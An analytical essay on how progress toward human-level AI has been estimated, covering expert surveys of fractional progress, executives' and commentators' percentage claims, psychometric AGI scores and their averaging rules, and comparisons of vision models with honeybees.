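Hanson told people to judge their field as researchers had conceived it twenty years before. Otherwise they could define the field around whatever had since worked, which would guarantee that it looked successful. This is a good rule, but later surveys didn't use it.

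In other respects the survey was very loose. One respondent, Timothy Meese, studies early vision in humans. Cardie gave 20 percent for language, and three years later Henry Kautz, an expert on much the same subject, gave 10. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, which researches the future of AI, noted in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* (2015) that Hanson collected his answers in conversation and that they agreed with his own view, so he may have inspired the agreement.

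AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) reports that four experts thought progress was speeding up, three thought it was steady and two thought it was slowing. The four who saw a speedup all answered in 2014 or later, and three of them said it had occurred within the previous five years. They were probably noticing deep learning, the training of large neural networks.

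### From a share to a date

Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away at current rates, and perhaps "a great many centuries". In this calculation, if a field covers a share *f* of the distance in *t* years, the whole distance takes *t* ÷ *f* years at the same speed, and *t* of those years have already passed.

years left = *t* ÷ *f* − *t*

If a field has covered 5 percent of the distance in 20 years, covering the rest at the same pace would take another 20 ÷ 0.05 − 20 = 380 years. An answer of 10 percent would mean 180 more years, 20 percent would mean 80, and 1 percent would mean 1,980.

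The formula is extremely sensitive to the estimated share when that share is small. An expert who thinks the share is about 7 percent but rounds it to 5 adds 114 years to the forecast. People answering a question like this in casual conversation don't distinguish 5 percent from 7, and they can't be expected to.

AI Impacts applied the formula to the answers Hanson collected, counting from 2020. The median wait was 372 years, which puts human-level AI in 2392. A single answer of 5 percent given in 2012 leads to the same year.

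Getting from subfields to AI as a whole required assuming that progress would continue at the average speed respondents had seen so far, and that human-level AI would arrive when the median subfield reached human level. AI Impacts spelled out both assumptions.

### The 2016 survey

In 2016 AI Impacts put a more careful version of the question to machine-learning researchers. Each named the area they had worked in longest and said how long they had worked in it. AI Impacts then asked them to consider where the area was when they started and where it would need to be for software to have "roughly human level abilities at the tasks studied in this area", and to estimate what fraction of that distance the area had covered so far.

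AI Impacts received 111 answers and used 107. It excluded anyone who put their area at 100 percent or more, because it wanted to estimate the progress still to come. In answer to a separate question, 67 percent of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area than in the first.

| Group | Answers | Median wait from 2020 | Year implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's experts | About 15 | 372 years | 2392 |
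| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 years | 2056 |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years in the area | 8 | 142 years | 2162 |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years in the area | 38 | 86 years | 2106 |
| 2016 survey, under 10 years in the area | 69 | 24 years | 2044 |

The overall figure matched another result from the same survey. When AI Impacts asked directly how many years it would take to have an even chance of human-level machine intelligence, the median answer was 40 years, which also gives 2056. The match is less reassuring than it looks, because later surveys showed that direct answers depend heavily on how the question is worded.

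The median wait implied by the answers was 32 years among respondents who named the whole of machine learning as their area, and 44 years among those who named a narrower area, such as robotics. This is puzzling because machine learning as a whole can hardly reach human level before its parts do. Either the two groups had different end points in mind or the answers are too noisy for a 12-year gap to mean much.

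### Why the waits differ so much

How long experts have worked in the field explains a large part of the gap between their estimates. Suppose a field covered 2 percent of the distance between 1996 and 2011, and another 8 percent between 2011 and 2016. A researcher who started in 1996 has seen an average of half a percentage point a year, and at that rate the remaining 90 percent would take 180 years. A colleague who started in 2011 has seen 1.6 points a year, which gives about 56 years. Their estimates differ by more than a century, even though they agree about what happened, because the first researcher's average includes the slower years.

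Hanson asked only people with at least 20 years in their field, while the typical respondent in 2016 had far less experience. When AI Impacts counted only respondents with 20 years or more, the wait implied by their answers rose from 36 years to 142. That group had only eight people, but the waits for all the groups are in the order we would expect if progress were accelerating.

AI Impacts also considers another explanation, that newcomers overrate the progress they have personally lived through. A later and much larger survey by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, provides weak evidence against this. It covered 2,778 researchers in 2023 and found that time in the field had no significant effect on their direct forecasts of human-level AI, though this comparison used only about 200 people. If veterans were simply harder to impress, we would expect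 them to forecast later dates too.

Experience can't explain the whole difference, because 142 is still far from 372. The two surveys also covered different subjects. Hanson's list included analogical reasoning and knowledge representation, which nobody named in 2016, when AI Impacts asked only machine-learning researchers. Those researchers worked in the part of AI that was advancing fastest, and they judged their area by the tasks it currently studied, whereas Hanson's rule was to go back to the original conception. Fields tend to drop tasks they can't make progress on, which makes the remaining distance look shorter.

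Another explanation on Grace's 2015 list is that people may use one scale to say how far a field has come and another to say whether it is accelerating. If a field has covered 5 percent of the distance and doubles that share every five years, it will pass 10, 20, 40 and 80 percent and arrive in about 22 years. Someone used to thinking in doublings would call this steady progress and answer "no acceleration". The formula would then assume steady progress in percentage points. If the first 5 percent had taken 20 years, it would give 380 years for the remaining 95 percent.

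People tend to be far too optimistic about when their own projects will be finished, and extrapolating from similar past cases usually corrects this. Grace also suggested that asking for a date might encourage this optimism, while asking about past progress might encourage extrapolation. In this case, however, asking about past progress worked much worse than asking for a date.

### Checking the estimates in 2026

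Hanson's answers are now old enough to test. The table takes five of them and continues each at a constant speed.

| Field and expert | Covered in 20 years | Covered by 2026 at the same speed | Human level at the same speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language, Cardie (2013) | 20% | 33% | 2093 |
| Language, Kautz (2016) | 10% | 15% | 2196 |
| Analogical reasoning, Mitchell (2012) | 5% | 8.5% | 2392 |
| Robotics, Legault (2016) | 5% | 7.5% | 2396 |
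| Robotic grasping, Dollar (2014) | Under 1% | Under 1.6% | After 3990 |

The language forecasts were far too low. In September 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 86.6 percent on SimpleBench, a set of trick questions about everyday situations, against 83.7 percent for a group of nine ordinary people. *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI* describes SimpleBench as the last public text-only test on which average people reliably beat the leading models. Nine people are a small comparison group, and passing every available test is not the same as having every human ability with language, but it is very hard to describe these systems as 15 or even 33 percent of the way there.

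There is no test of analogy that everyone accepts. ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions, comes fairly close to being a test of it, because a player has to apply what it worked out on one level to the next. GPT-6 Astra usually needed fewer actions than the median human on these games. On that evidence, 8.5 percent is also far too low.

Robots still fall well short of people. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5, released in November 2026, untied a ribbon bow in 70 percent of attempts and folded trousers in 40 percent. Most adults manage both almost every time. No formula converts these success rates into a share of the distance, but "under 1.6 percent" seems a poor description of a machine that can often untie a bow, especially when the previous version never could.

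The assumption of constant speed failed. If language did reach human level in 2026, and Kautz was right about 10 percent in 2016, the field covered 10 percent of the distance in twenty years and the other 90 percent in the next ten, which is 18 times as fast. Alternatively, Kautz's 10 percent was too low because researchers had already done more of the necessary work than anyone realised. Without a unit of distance, nobody can tell which explanation is right, even after the field reaches human level, so the 10 percent estimate is a poor basis for a forecast.

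Two thirds of the 2016 respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their careers, so AI Impacts cautioned that its estimates might be too long. But the survey did not measure how much faster. Separate estimates of the share of the distance covered in each half would have allowed at least a crude correction.

The assumption about the median subfield looks doubtful too. It treats subfields as advancing separately, with human-level AI arriving when half of them have reached human level. But one method, training large neural networks on huge amounts of data, improved language, translation and analogy together. Grace and colleagues point out that many areas in their survey are methods, such as reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards). If one method is enough to produce human-level AI, the others never need to reach human level.

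Hanson's experts were better at ranking some fields than at estimating when they would reach human level. Among fields not already past human level, they gave language the highest share and grasping one of the lowest, and language is still far ahead of grasping in 2026. But they gave both analogy and robotics 5 percent, and those two fields have since progressed at very different rates.

The projected waits from the 2016 survey are harder to check, because even the shortest ends in 2044. Grace and colleagues repeated the question in 2023, and the median projected wait was 19 years, ending in about 2042. They considered this an overestimate because 60 percent of respondents still reported accelerating progress.

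Asking directly for dates brought its own problems. In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast gave an even chance that, by 2047, unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The corresponding year for the full automation of every occupation was 2116, although the two milestones sound nearly the same. The form of the question also mattered. People asked for the year matching a given probability put human-level AI 17 years away, while those asked for the probability for a given year put it 34 years away.

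One of the milestones in that survey was solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, without further human input. Respondents put the even-odds date for this later than 2047, by which point machines were already supposed to be able to do every human task. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem more than twenty years before that. Experts had also disagreed widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which a quarter of experts gave an 81 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave only 30 percent. It also notes that experts have no track record at predicting AGI, so nobody knows how to correct their forecasts.

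Short-range forecasts have a better but uneven record. A panel of experts predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that a model scored 33 percent on one batch of the problems soon after the survey closed. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that people who entered a forecasting exercise for 2025 were about right on benchmark scores but underestimated revenue. Their median date for AI that beats humans at every cognitive task was 2030. Predicting scores on named tests a year ahead is far easier than judging how much of an unmeasured distance remains.

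### Brockman's 70 to 80 percent

In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, an interview published by Kantrowitz, Brockman was asked whether AGI had arrived, as Jensen Huang claimed. He first said that where to draw the line was more of a "vibe" than science, but when pressed, he said he was "basically like 70-80% there". His personal definition covers the intellectual tasks people do on a computer, and AI can be uneven across them so long as its weakest performance is good enough.

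Brockman at least specified the end point, but he gave no starting point, list of tasks or method. His wording leaves open whether the number is a share of the distance, a share of tasks or a degree of confidence. Later in the interview he said that new models had gone from doing about 20 percent of a person's tasks to about 80 percent. Someone could in principle count tasks like that, but he didn't mention a count.

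Brockman expected AGI "within the next couple of years". Five months later, at the launch of GPT-6 Astra, he told reporters, "For me personally, I do think we're there" (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Reaching AGI*). Covering the last 20 to 30 percentage points in five months means four to six points a month. At that rate, going from zero to 100 would have taken 17 to 25 months, but OpenAI had been working on AGI since 2015. His points therefore either vary greatly in size or don't measure distance.

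Brockman has an obvious interest in a high number, because he is president of a company that sells AI and needs investors to pay for enormous amounts of computing. He also used part of the interview to defend OpenAI's decision to drop its video generator and concentrate on its GPT models, which he said would lead to AGI. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) argues that AGI has become a marketing term and that Brockman was using it as one. At the launch, Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He also said that AGI no longer triggered anything in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, which suggests that the 2025 arrangement for an expert panel has lapsed.

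Brockman could still be right. He sees unreleased models before almost anyone else, so his hunch may be well informed. But because he gives only a number, outsiders can't tell whether it reflects what he knows or what it suits him to say.

Buntz presented the figure alongside the views of Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who calls language models "deeply flawed imitators" and thinks AGI may be the wrong goal for now. Marcus offered no percentage. He, too, has a stake in the question, because his reputation is tied to his argument, made for more than two decades, that neural networks fail outside the material they were trained on. The remarks date from October 2025, and results on unfamiliar games since then are evidence against his argument.

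### Thompson's countdown

Alan D. Thompson created the countdown that stood at 97 percent when Brockman estimated 70 to 80 percent. Thompson is an AI consultant who formerly chaired a committee for gifted families at Mensa, the high-IQ society. His countdown had reached 99 percent by November 2026.

Thompson pictures his median human as a 30-year-old woman in India who speaks two languages and has an average IQ. But under his formal definition, a machine must understand the world as well as "any human, in practically every field", a far higher standard than the median. He rejects the test-based framework that scored GPT-5 at just under 60 percent, partly because it uses well-educated people as the benchmark and ignores physical abilities.

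His method is more open than Brockman's. He publishes a dated log of every step, usually with a link to the result that prompted it. He also set some milestones in advance, so readers can check whether he followed his own plan. He put truthfulness at around 50 percent, a language model controlling a robot body at around 60, and making coffee in an unfamiliar house at around 80.

Thompson didn't follow it closely. The countdown passed 50 percent in the summer of 2023 and 80 percent in September 2024, but in his table of abilities, machines achieve truthfulness and pass the coffee test only in 2026. He moved the countdown past 80 percent because of OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons in text and has no body. The same table lists furniture assembly as achieved in 2026, but in his log for November he calls it the last thing missing. There is no rule for how many points a result is worth, so the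 size of each step is Thompson's judgement, just as the 5 percent was Mitchell's.

Thompson sells a newsletter about AI, gives talks, and advises companies and governments. A number that keeps approaching 100 is good publicity for this work. But he has held the countdown at 99 through several impressive announcements, which someone interested only in publicity might not have done.

Some of his readers extrapolated from the countdown in 2023, much as AI Impacts had extrapolated from its survey. They predicted that the countdown would reach 100 percent in January 2025, July 2025, July 2026 or October 2026, but it had not done so by any of those dates. It had slowed, rising 24 points in the 11 months to December 2024 but only 11 points in the next 21 months. Taken at face value, this means that AI progressed much more slowly in the period when it went from struggling with research-level mathematics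 to solving a Millennium Prize problem.

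## Scoring AI on tests of human mental abilities

Thompson decides for himself how many points each result adds to his countdown. Psychologists have scored human abilities by fixed rules for more than a century, and several groups of researchers now try to score AI similarly. The best-known attempt, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), produced the 57 percent for GPT-5 that AI Frontiers used in its forecast. It defines AGI as AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. The paper divides that adult's abilities into dozens of small tests, sets standards for passing them, and adds up the points.

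### Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory

The tests follow Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, a model of human mental abilities named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. It builds on work from 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests have little in common. He attributed this to a general factor, a single statistical factor that accounts for much of the correlation between test scores.

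Psychologists find such factors with factor analysis, a method for inferring a few hidden quantities that could produce the correlations among many tests. In the simplest case, there is one hidden factor, and each test has a "loading" that measures how closely its scores follow the factor. The correlation between two tests should then equal the product of their loadings.

correlation = loading of test A × loading of test B

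If a vocabulary test has a loading of 0.8 on the general factor and a pattern puzzle has one of 0.7, their scores should correlate at 0.56 (0.8 × 0.7). Suppose a reading test also has a loading of 0.7, but its scores correlate with vocabulary scores at 0.75. Reading and vocabulary probably share something narrower than the general factor, such as knowledge of words, so the psychologist adds another factor for it.

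In 1993 Carroll reanalysed more than 460 sets of test data and found three levels of mental ability. The general factor is at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing are in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities, such as remembering a short list of digits, are at the bottom. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, nearly all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals have moved towards the CHC model since the late 1990s. They build their own score from the broad and narrow abilities.

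### How a model earns points

The AGI score covers ten broad abilities, each worth up to 10 points, so the total out of 100 doubles as a percentage.

| Ability | Examples of what the tests require | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Science, history, common sense, popular culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Counting letters, understanding documents, writing essays | 6 | 10 |
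| Mathematics | Arithmetic, geometry, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Logic puzzles, finding a hidden rule, planning a trip | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Reordering a list, answering questions about a film just shown | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling a story, a face or a procedure days later | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing uses for a pencil, not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
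| Visual processing | Recognising objects, rotating shapes mentally, making images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech, keeping a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, reacting to a signal, moving a mouse pointer | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The first version of the paper gave GPT-5 58 percent.

Some of the tests come from schools and clinics. A model earns both points for science if it gets the top mark in at least two of physics, chemistry and biology on Advanced Placement exams, which American high-school students take for university credit. One point for "adaptation" depends on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the player sorts cards by an unstated rule, is told only whether each choice was right, and has to notice when the rule changes without warning. A model earns the point if it makes fewer than 15 errors. Other tests are existing AI benchmarks with a pass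 mark, such as 95 percent on a set of grade-school arithmetic problems.

The memory-storage tests check whether a model can remember material it can no longer reread. In one, the tester gives the model a 3,000-word story, then 48 hours' worth of other experiences, and then asks about the plot in a new session with outside tools switched off. GPT-4 and GPT-5 score zero on all the storage tests. AI Frontiers compares this to amnesia, because both models learn nothing lasting after their training ends and start afresh with every session.

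Because of the pass marks, a model can improve a lot without gaining a point. Visual reasoning is worth two points, which a model earns only by passing every test in the category. One of these is SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning with a pass mark of 80 percent. AI Frontiers reports that on part of SPACE, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 43.8 percent in 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8 percent, while people average 88.9 percent. GPT-5 closed 60 percent of the gap between GPT-4o and people but still got zero points for visual reasoning.

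Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* treats a score of 100 percent as the human level, but most people would score lower. Full marks for induction (working out a rule from examples) require a place in the top tenth of people on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of completing visual patterns, so about nine in ten people would lose at least a point. The ten points for speed each require at least the average speed of a well-educated adult, and six points for fluency (producing ideas and names quickly) use a similar standard. If half of well-educated adults reach each of these averages, the group earns an average of about 5 of the 10 points for speed and 3 of the 6 for fluency, so its average total can be no higher than about 92, even with perfect marks on everything else.

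Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 100 percent represents someone "highly proficient" who has mastered everything on the list. But they report no total score for any group of people, so nobody knows what a typical well-educated adult would score. If that score were 80 percent, GPT-5's would be 71 percent as high.

### Scores for newer models

Nobody seems to have published a total score for a 2026 model. In August 2026, the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5.

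The score would miss much of what has happened since. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics, so solving the Navier–Stokes problem would not have raised its score. Of the 43 points it missed, the most were in memory storage (10), followed by speed (7), then working memory, memory retrieval and visual processing (6 each).

Newer models have probably gained at least one of those points. GPT-5 scored zero for adaptation, and Hendrycks and colleagues describe ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions, as related to their card-sorting test. GPT-6 Astra did well enough on those games that it would probably pass the card-sorting test. AGI Society also lists Astra's scores of 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer. Neither score helps much in estimating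 an AGI score, because all the mathematics points had already been earned and operating a computer counts for very little.

A model's total score in 2026 would depend heavily on what the tester counts as memory. A model can make up for poor memory by rereading a long record of its earlier work or searching stored documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and do not count them as long-term memory, because they expect the workarounds to fail on tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated experience. A more lenient tester could give the same model up to 10 more points.

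### Averages that penalise imbalance

An ordinary average lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. Fourati (2025) argues in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every essential area, and replaces this average with a family of averages called generalised means.

generalised mean = ((*s*₁^*p* + *s*₂^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) ÷ *n*)^(1/*p*)

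Here *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are the scores for the *n* abilities, and *p* controls how much a high score can compensate for a low one. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which multiplies the *n* scores together and takes the *n*th root. A *p* of −1 gives the harmonic mean, which gives low scores more influence, and as *p* falls without limit the result approaches the lowest score. For a system that scores 100 on one ability and 25 on another, the four results are 62.5, 50, 40 and 25.

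The choice between an arithmetic and a geometric mean matters most when a score is zero. A system that scores 100 percent on nine abilities and 0 on a tenth has an arithmetic mean of 90 percent but a geometric mean of 0, because the geometric mean multiplies the scores together. If the tenth score rises to 1 percent, the arithmetic mean rises to 90.1 percent and the geometric mean to about 63 percent.

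Fourati's final "coherence" score is the average of the generalised mean over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. The calculation uses the published ability scores from the version of the paper that reports a total of 58 percent.

| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (*p* = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| *p* = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean (*p* = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean (*p* = −1) | 0% | 0% |
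| Coherence score (average over *p*) | 7% | 24% |

GPT-5 scores 0 for memory storage, so its geometric mean should also be 0. It comes out at 16 percent because Fourati replaces every zero with a tiny positive number, in effect a millionth of the human level, so that a single zero doesn't reduce the whole mean to 0. If the replacement were a thousandth, GPT-5's geometric mean would be about 31 percent, and if it were a trillionth, about 4 percent. No test can distinguish a thousandth of human memory from a trillionth, so the 16 percent means very little. The coherence score is much less sensitive to this choice and would fall only from 24 to about 22 percent if the zero were left in place.

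Strict averages also depend on how abilities are divided. Until a revision in 2018, CHC theory treated the storage and retrieval of long-term memories as one broad ability. Merging them again gives GPT-5 20 percent for memory as a whole and leaves it with no zeros. This raises its arithmetic mean from 57 to 61 percent and its geometric mean from 0 to 54 percent. Splitting abilities can lower a strict average sharply. GPT-5's 70 percent for on-the-spot reasoning is a sum of narrower scores, one of them zero, and Fourati calculates that their weighted geometric mean would be 19 percent. The same change lowers its auditory processing score from 60 percent to almost nothing. Fourati concludes that even 24 percent is too generous, but someone who prefers a low number can get one by dividing abilities more finely.

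Fourati supports the coherence score by noting that it is close to results on difficult reasoning tests. Versions of GPT-5 scored about 10 and 18 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, and GPT-4 scored about 6 percent on a hard collection of language problems. This is weak support because each test has its own difficulty and end point, so two percentages can be close by chance. A comparison with GPT-5's 70.8 percent on SPACE would have made even the arithmetic mean look too low.

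### Whether GPT-5 was halfway to AGI

AI Frontiers described GPT-5 as "roughly halfway to AGI". If "halfway" means the model has earned about half the points on a list, the arithmetic mean is the right rule. It is also easy to check, because every point comes from a particular test.

The arithmetic mean is a poor guide to what share of human work a system could do, because most jobs draw on several abilities at once. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power. They warn that a system that scored 90 percent in total but had no memory storage would be severely limited, and they recommend publishing the ten separate scores as well as the total.

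However, the strict rules give strange results when applied to people. Someone blind from birth would score zero for visual processing, and therefore zero on the overall geometric mean, yet many blind people are lawyers, programmers and scientists. Henry Molaison lost the ability to form lasting new memories of facts and events after brain surgery in 1953, but his intelligence-test scores stayed at least average. A very low score would be an absurd estimate of his intelligence, though a reasonable one of his independence, since he needed other people to look after him for the rest of his life. A strict average is better suited to measuring whether a system can manage alone.

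None of these averages measures how much time or effort remains, though many people will interpret "halfway" that way. If each score kept rising as fast as it did in the 29 months between the releases of GPT-4 and GPT-5, the arithmetic score would reach 100 percent in early 2029 and the coherence score in 2036. Both projections use the same models and test results, so the seven-year difference comes entirely from the averaging rule.

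The slower forecast could also become obsolete quickly. Fourati considers a hypothetical successor to GPT-5 that scores 30 percent for memory storage and is otherwise unchanged. Its arithmetic mean is only three points higher, but its coherence score by Fourati's formula is about 55 percent, more than double GPT-5's.

Adam Khoja, who co-authored the AGI score and wrote the AI Frontiers article, based his forecast on the remaining barriers instead of an average. He expected ordinary engineering to be enough to fix the problems with vision, hearing, speed and invented facts, but he thought memory storage would need a breakthrough comparable to OpenAI's first reasoning model in 2024. He gave a 50 percent chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95 percent by the end of 2028, and an 80 percent chance by the end of 2030.

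### Comparing abilities separately

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, avoids the averaging problem by not calculating a total. It proposes ten "cognitive faculties". Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each combine several of the basic eight. Speed, which counts for a tenth of the AGI score, is not one of the ten faculties because it depends partly on hardware. The researchers would measure it separately.

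Burnell and colleagues also plan to collect much better human data than Hendrycks and colleagues, who rely on pass marks, some of which come from earlier studies of people. They want a large sample of adults to do the same tasks as the AI system, with the same instructions, answer format and tools. The sample would be demographically representative but limited to people who have finished secondary school, whereas some other researchers want to base their scales on the world population. The system's result for each faculty would be the percentage of the sample that it outperforms.

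These percentages are easy to understand, but they only rank the system among people and don't measure how far ahead or behind it is. If human scores follow a bell curve, a system needs a smaller improvement in its score to go from outscoring 40 percent of people to 60 percent than to go from 99 percent to 99.9 percent.

Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the human median on all ten faculties would match at least half of the sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but few people would be above the median on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be. Human abilities are related, however, and if every pair correlated at 0.5, the proportion would be one in 11.

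So far the profiles are only a proposal, illustrated with three imaginary systems. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and are working with academic researchers to fill them.

They would test the whole system a company provides, including its built-in tools, because the parts are becoming harder to separate and the model alone may behave very differently from the product. They admit that if a system can search the internet during a history test, the test no longer measures its memory. Giving the human participants the same access makes the comparison fairer, but the test still doesn't measure what either side remembers.

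The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, also compares abilities one by one. Its AI Capability Indicators, introduced in 2025, consist of nine scales, including language, social interaction, creativity, vision and handling objects. Each scale has five levels, and level 5 corresponds to full human ability. Experts placed the AI of late 2024 at level 2 or 3 on every scale.

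The OECD uses human data more loosely than DeepMind proposes to. Human abilities define the top of each scale, and experts use benchmarks and other published evidence to judge which level AI has reached. People and machines do not take a common set of tests. The levels are ordinal, so level 3 out of 5 does not mean 60 percent. But the OECD includes physical abilities, which Hendrycks and colleagues leave out. Someone deciding whether AI could do a particular job may also find a description of a level more useful than a percentage.

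### Whether human tests work on machines

A test that works well for people may not measure the same ability in a machine. Psychologists face a similar problem when they compare groups of people. An English vocabulary test, for example, underestimates the verbal ability of someone who started learning English last year. A fair comparison requires a test that measures the same ability in the same way in both groups. This condition, called measurement invariance, holds when people or machines with equal ability have the same probability of getting each score, whichever group they belong to.

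P(score | ability, group) = P(score | ability)

Suppose a person's score on some test is 20 plus ten times their ability, while a model's score is 50 plus ten times its ability, because the model has memorised many of the answers. A score of 70 then indicates an ability of 5 in the person but only 2 in the model, and someone who saw only the scores could not tell that the abilities differed.

GPT-4's results suggest that at least some of the tests don't measure the same ability in AI as in people. It got full marks for writing essays and no points for tasks such as counting the letters in a word, a combination that would be very surprising in an adult. Hendrycks and colleagues connect the failure to tokens, which language models process instead of single letters. The letter test therefore reflects how the model receives text, which has little to do with literacy.

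According to AI Frontiers, top models scored 15 to 40 points higher on Raven's matrices when they received the puzzles as written descriptions than when they received the original images. An engineer found that enlarging the puzzles in an earlier version of ARC-AGI made models do much worse, though the logic was the same and people would hardly notice the change. Khoja concludes that the models mainly had trouble seeing the puzzles, and that they reasoned better than their scores implied.

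A proper check of invariance would give many people and many models the same tests and see whether the same factors appear in both groups with the same loadings. Far fewer models than people are available to test, and models from the same company often share training data and methods. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two 2024 studies in which AI systems' abilities correlated strongly with the amount of computation used to train them. That correlation could produce something resembling a general factor among models even if it reflected only how much their developers had spent.

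Hendrycks and colleagues accept part of this objection. They warn that tests of on-the-spot reasoning, which predict people's performance on other mental tests well, may not do so for AI. They therefore give all ten abilities the same weight and treat a good score on Raven's matrices as evidence of abstract reasoning only. This avoids mistaking skill at puzzles for general intelligence, but it doesn't establish that the puzzles measure abstract reasoning equally well in people and machines.

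A model may also score well by recalling answers to test questions that were in its training data. Advanced Placement questions and many AI benchmarks are on the internet. Hendrycks and colleagues advise testers to reword questions or use similar new ones, and they keep their own two sets of Raven's puzzles private. In their scheme, many passes are provisional until the model also passes checks for memorisation. Burnell and colleagues would go further by keeping all questions secret and having an independent auditor check both the tasks and the results. They would also vary the format of the tasks so that a model could not do well just through familiarity with one kind of question.

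Another objection is that intelligence tests leave out most of what healthy people have in common. Factor analysis relies on differences between people. If everyone has an ability to the same degree, scores for it don't vary and can't correlate with anything, so no factor appears, however important the ability is. Test designers also have little reason to include a question that every adult gets right. An AI system could therefore do very well on a standard intelligence test and still lack an ability that every healthy adult has.

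Hendrycks and colleagues deal with this partly by adding easy tasks. They ask what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete, and whether the events in a short video are physically possible. In 2025, the best models did only slightly better than chance on one such video test, which shows why these tasks belong in the score. But they leave out touch and movement because they want to measure the mind separately from the body.

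DeepMind's list has a broader basis, because Burnell and colleagues also draw on laboratory experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients. Patients are especially informative about abilities that everyone else shares. Psychologists learned from Molaison's surgery that a person can lose the ability to store new facts but still be able to reason. They could hardly have discovered this by comparing the scores of healthy people. Machines may lack other abilities that no known injury removes, and those are the hardest to write tests for.

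## Ranking AI against animals

Animals can't read instructions or answer questions, so researchers who study their minds have invented tests that need neither. These tests also suit machines, so researchers can use them to check claims that AI has reached the level of an insect or a cat. Moravec based his insect and lizard levels only on computing power. Ranking by behaviour requires an animal and a machine that have attempted the same task, and few such pairs exist.

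### A honeybee and an image classifier

To justify basing her forecast on the brain's computing power, Ajeya Cotra claimed that vision models were about as good as bees at visual tasks and used a similar amount of computation. Eleni Shor, an intern at Open Philanthropy, checked the claim in *How does bee learning compare with machine learning?* (2021), posted online under the name guicost.

Shor took the bees' results from an experiment that Zhang and colleagues published in 2004. A bee flew into a maze and saw a sample picture in the first chamber. From the second chamber it could see four more pictures on the far wall of the third, each with a tube beside it. Only the tube beside the matching picture led to sugar water. For three days, the matching picture was an exact copy of the sample. Then it was a different picture from the same category: star-shaped flowers, round flowers, plant stems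 or landscapes. The bees chose correctly about 60 percent of the time in this second task, compared with 25 percent expected from guessing, though nobody had trained them to sort pictures into categories.

Shor wanted a model that worked with similar pictures and did about as well as the bees. The bees saw the pictures from so far away that each probably looked about 20 pixels wide, and the closest standard dataset had pictures 32 pixels wide. In the usual test on that dataset, a model sees one example from each of five categories and then has to categorize a new picture. Five options are harder than four, so Shor estimated that the bees' 60 percent was equivalent to about 55 percent on this test. Published models all did better, scoring from about 70 to 90 percent, so Shor chose the weakest, which scored 72.8 percent.

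The model needed about 2 × 10⁷ operations to classify a picture. Shor estimated the bee brain's computation using Carlsmith's method for the human brain. A bee has about a million neurons and a billion synapses, which gives roughly 1.3 × 10¹⁰ operations a second. About a third of the neurons are in the mushroom bodies, the brain regions that Shor took to be mostly responsible for learning and visual processing. Shor assumed that a bee takes five seconds to classify a picture.

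4 × 10⁹ operations per second × 5 seconds = 2 × 10¹⁰ operations per picture

On these figures, the bee used about a thousand times as much computation as the model and got worse results. But the ratio is very uncertain. Shor used middle values from Carlsmith's ranges for how often synapses pass on signals and how much computation each signal and each neuron represents. The low and high ends of those ranges would give ratios of about 17 and 90,000. The five seconds allowed for the bee's decision is also a guess. If the bee decided in half a second, the ratio would fall to about 100.

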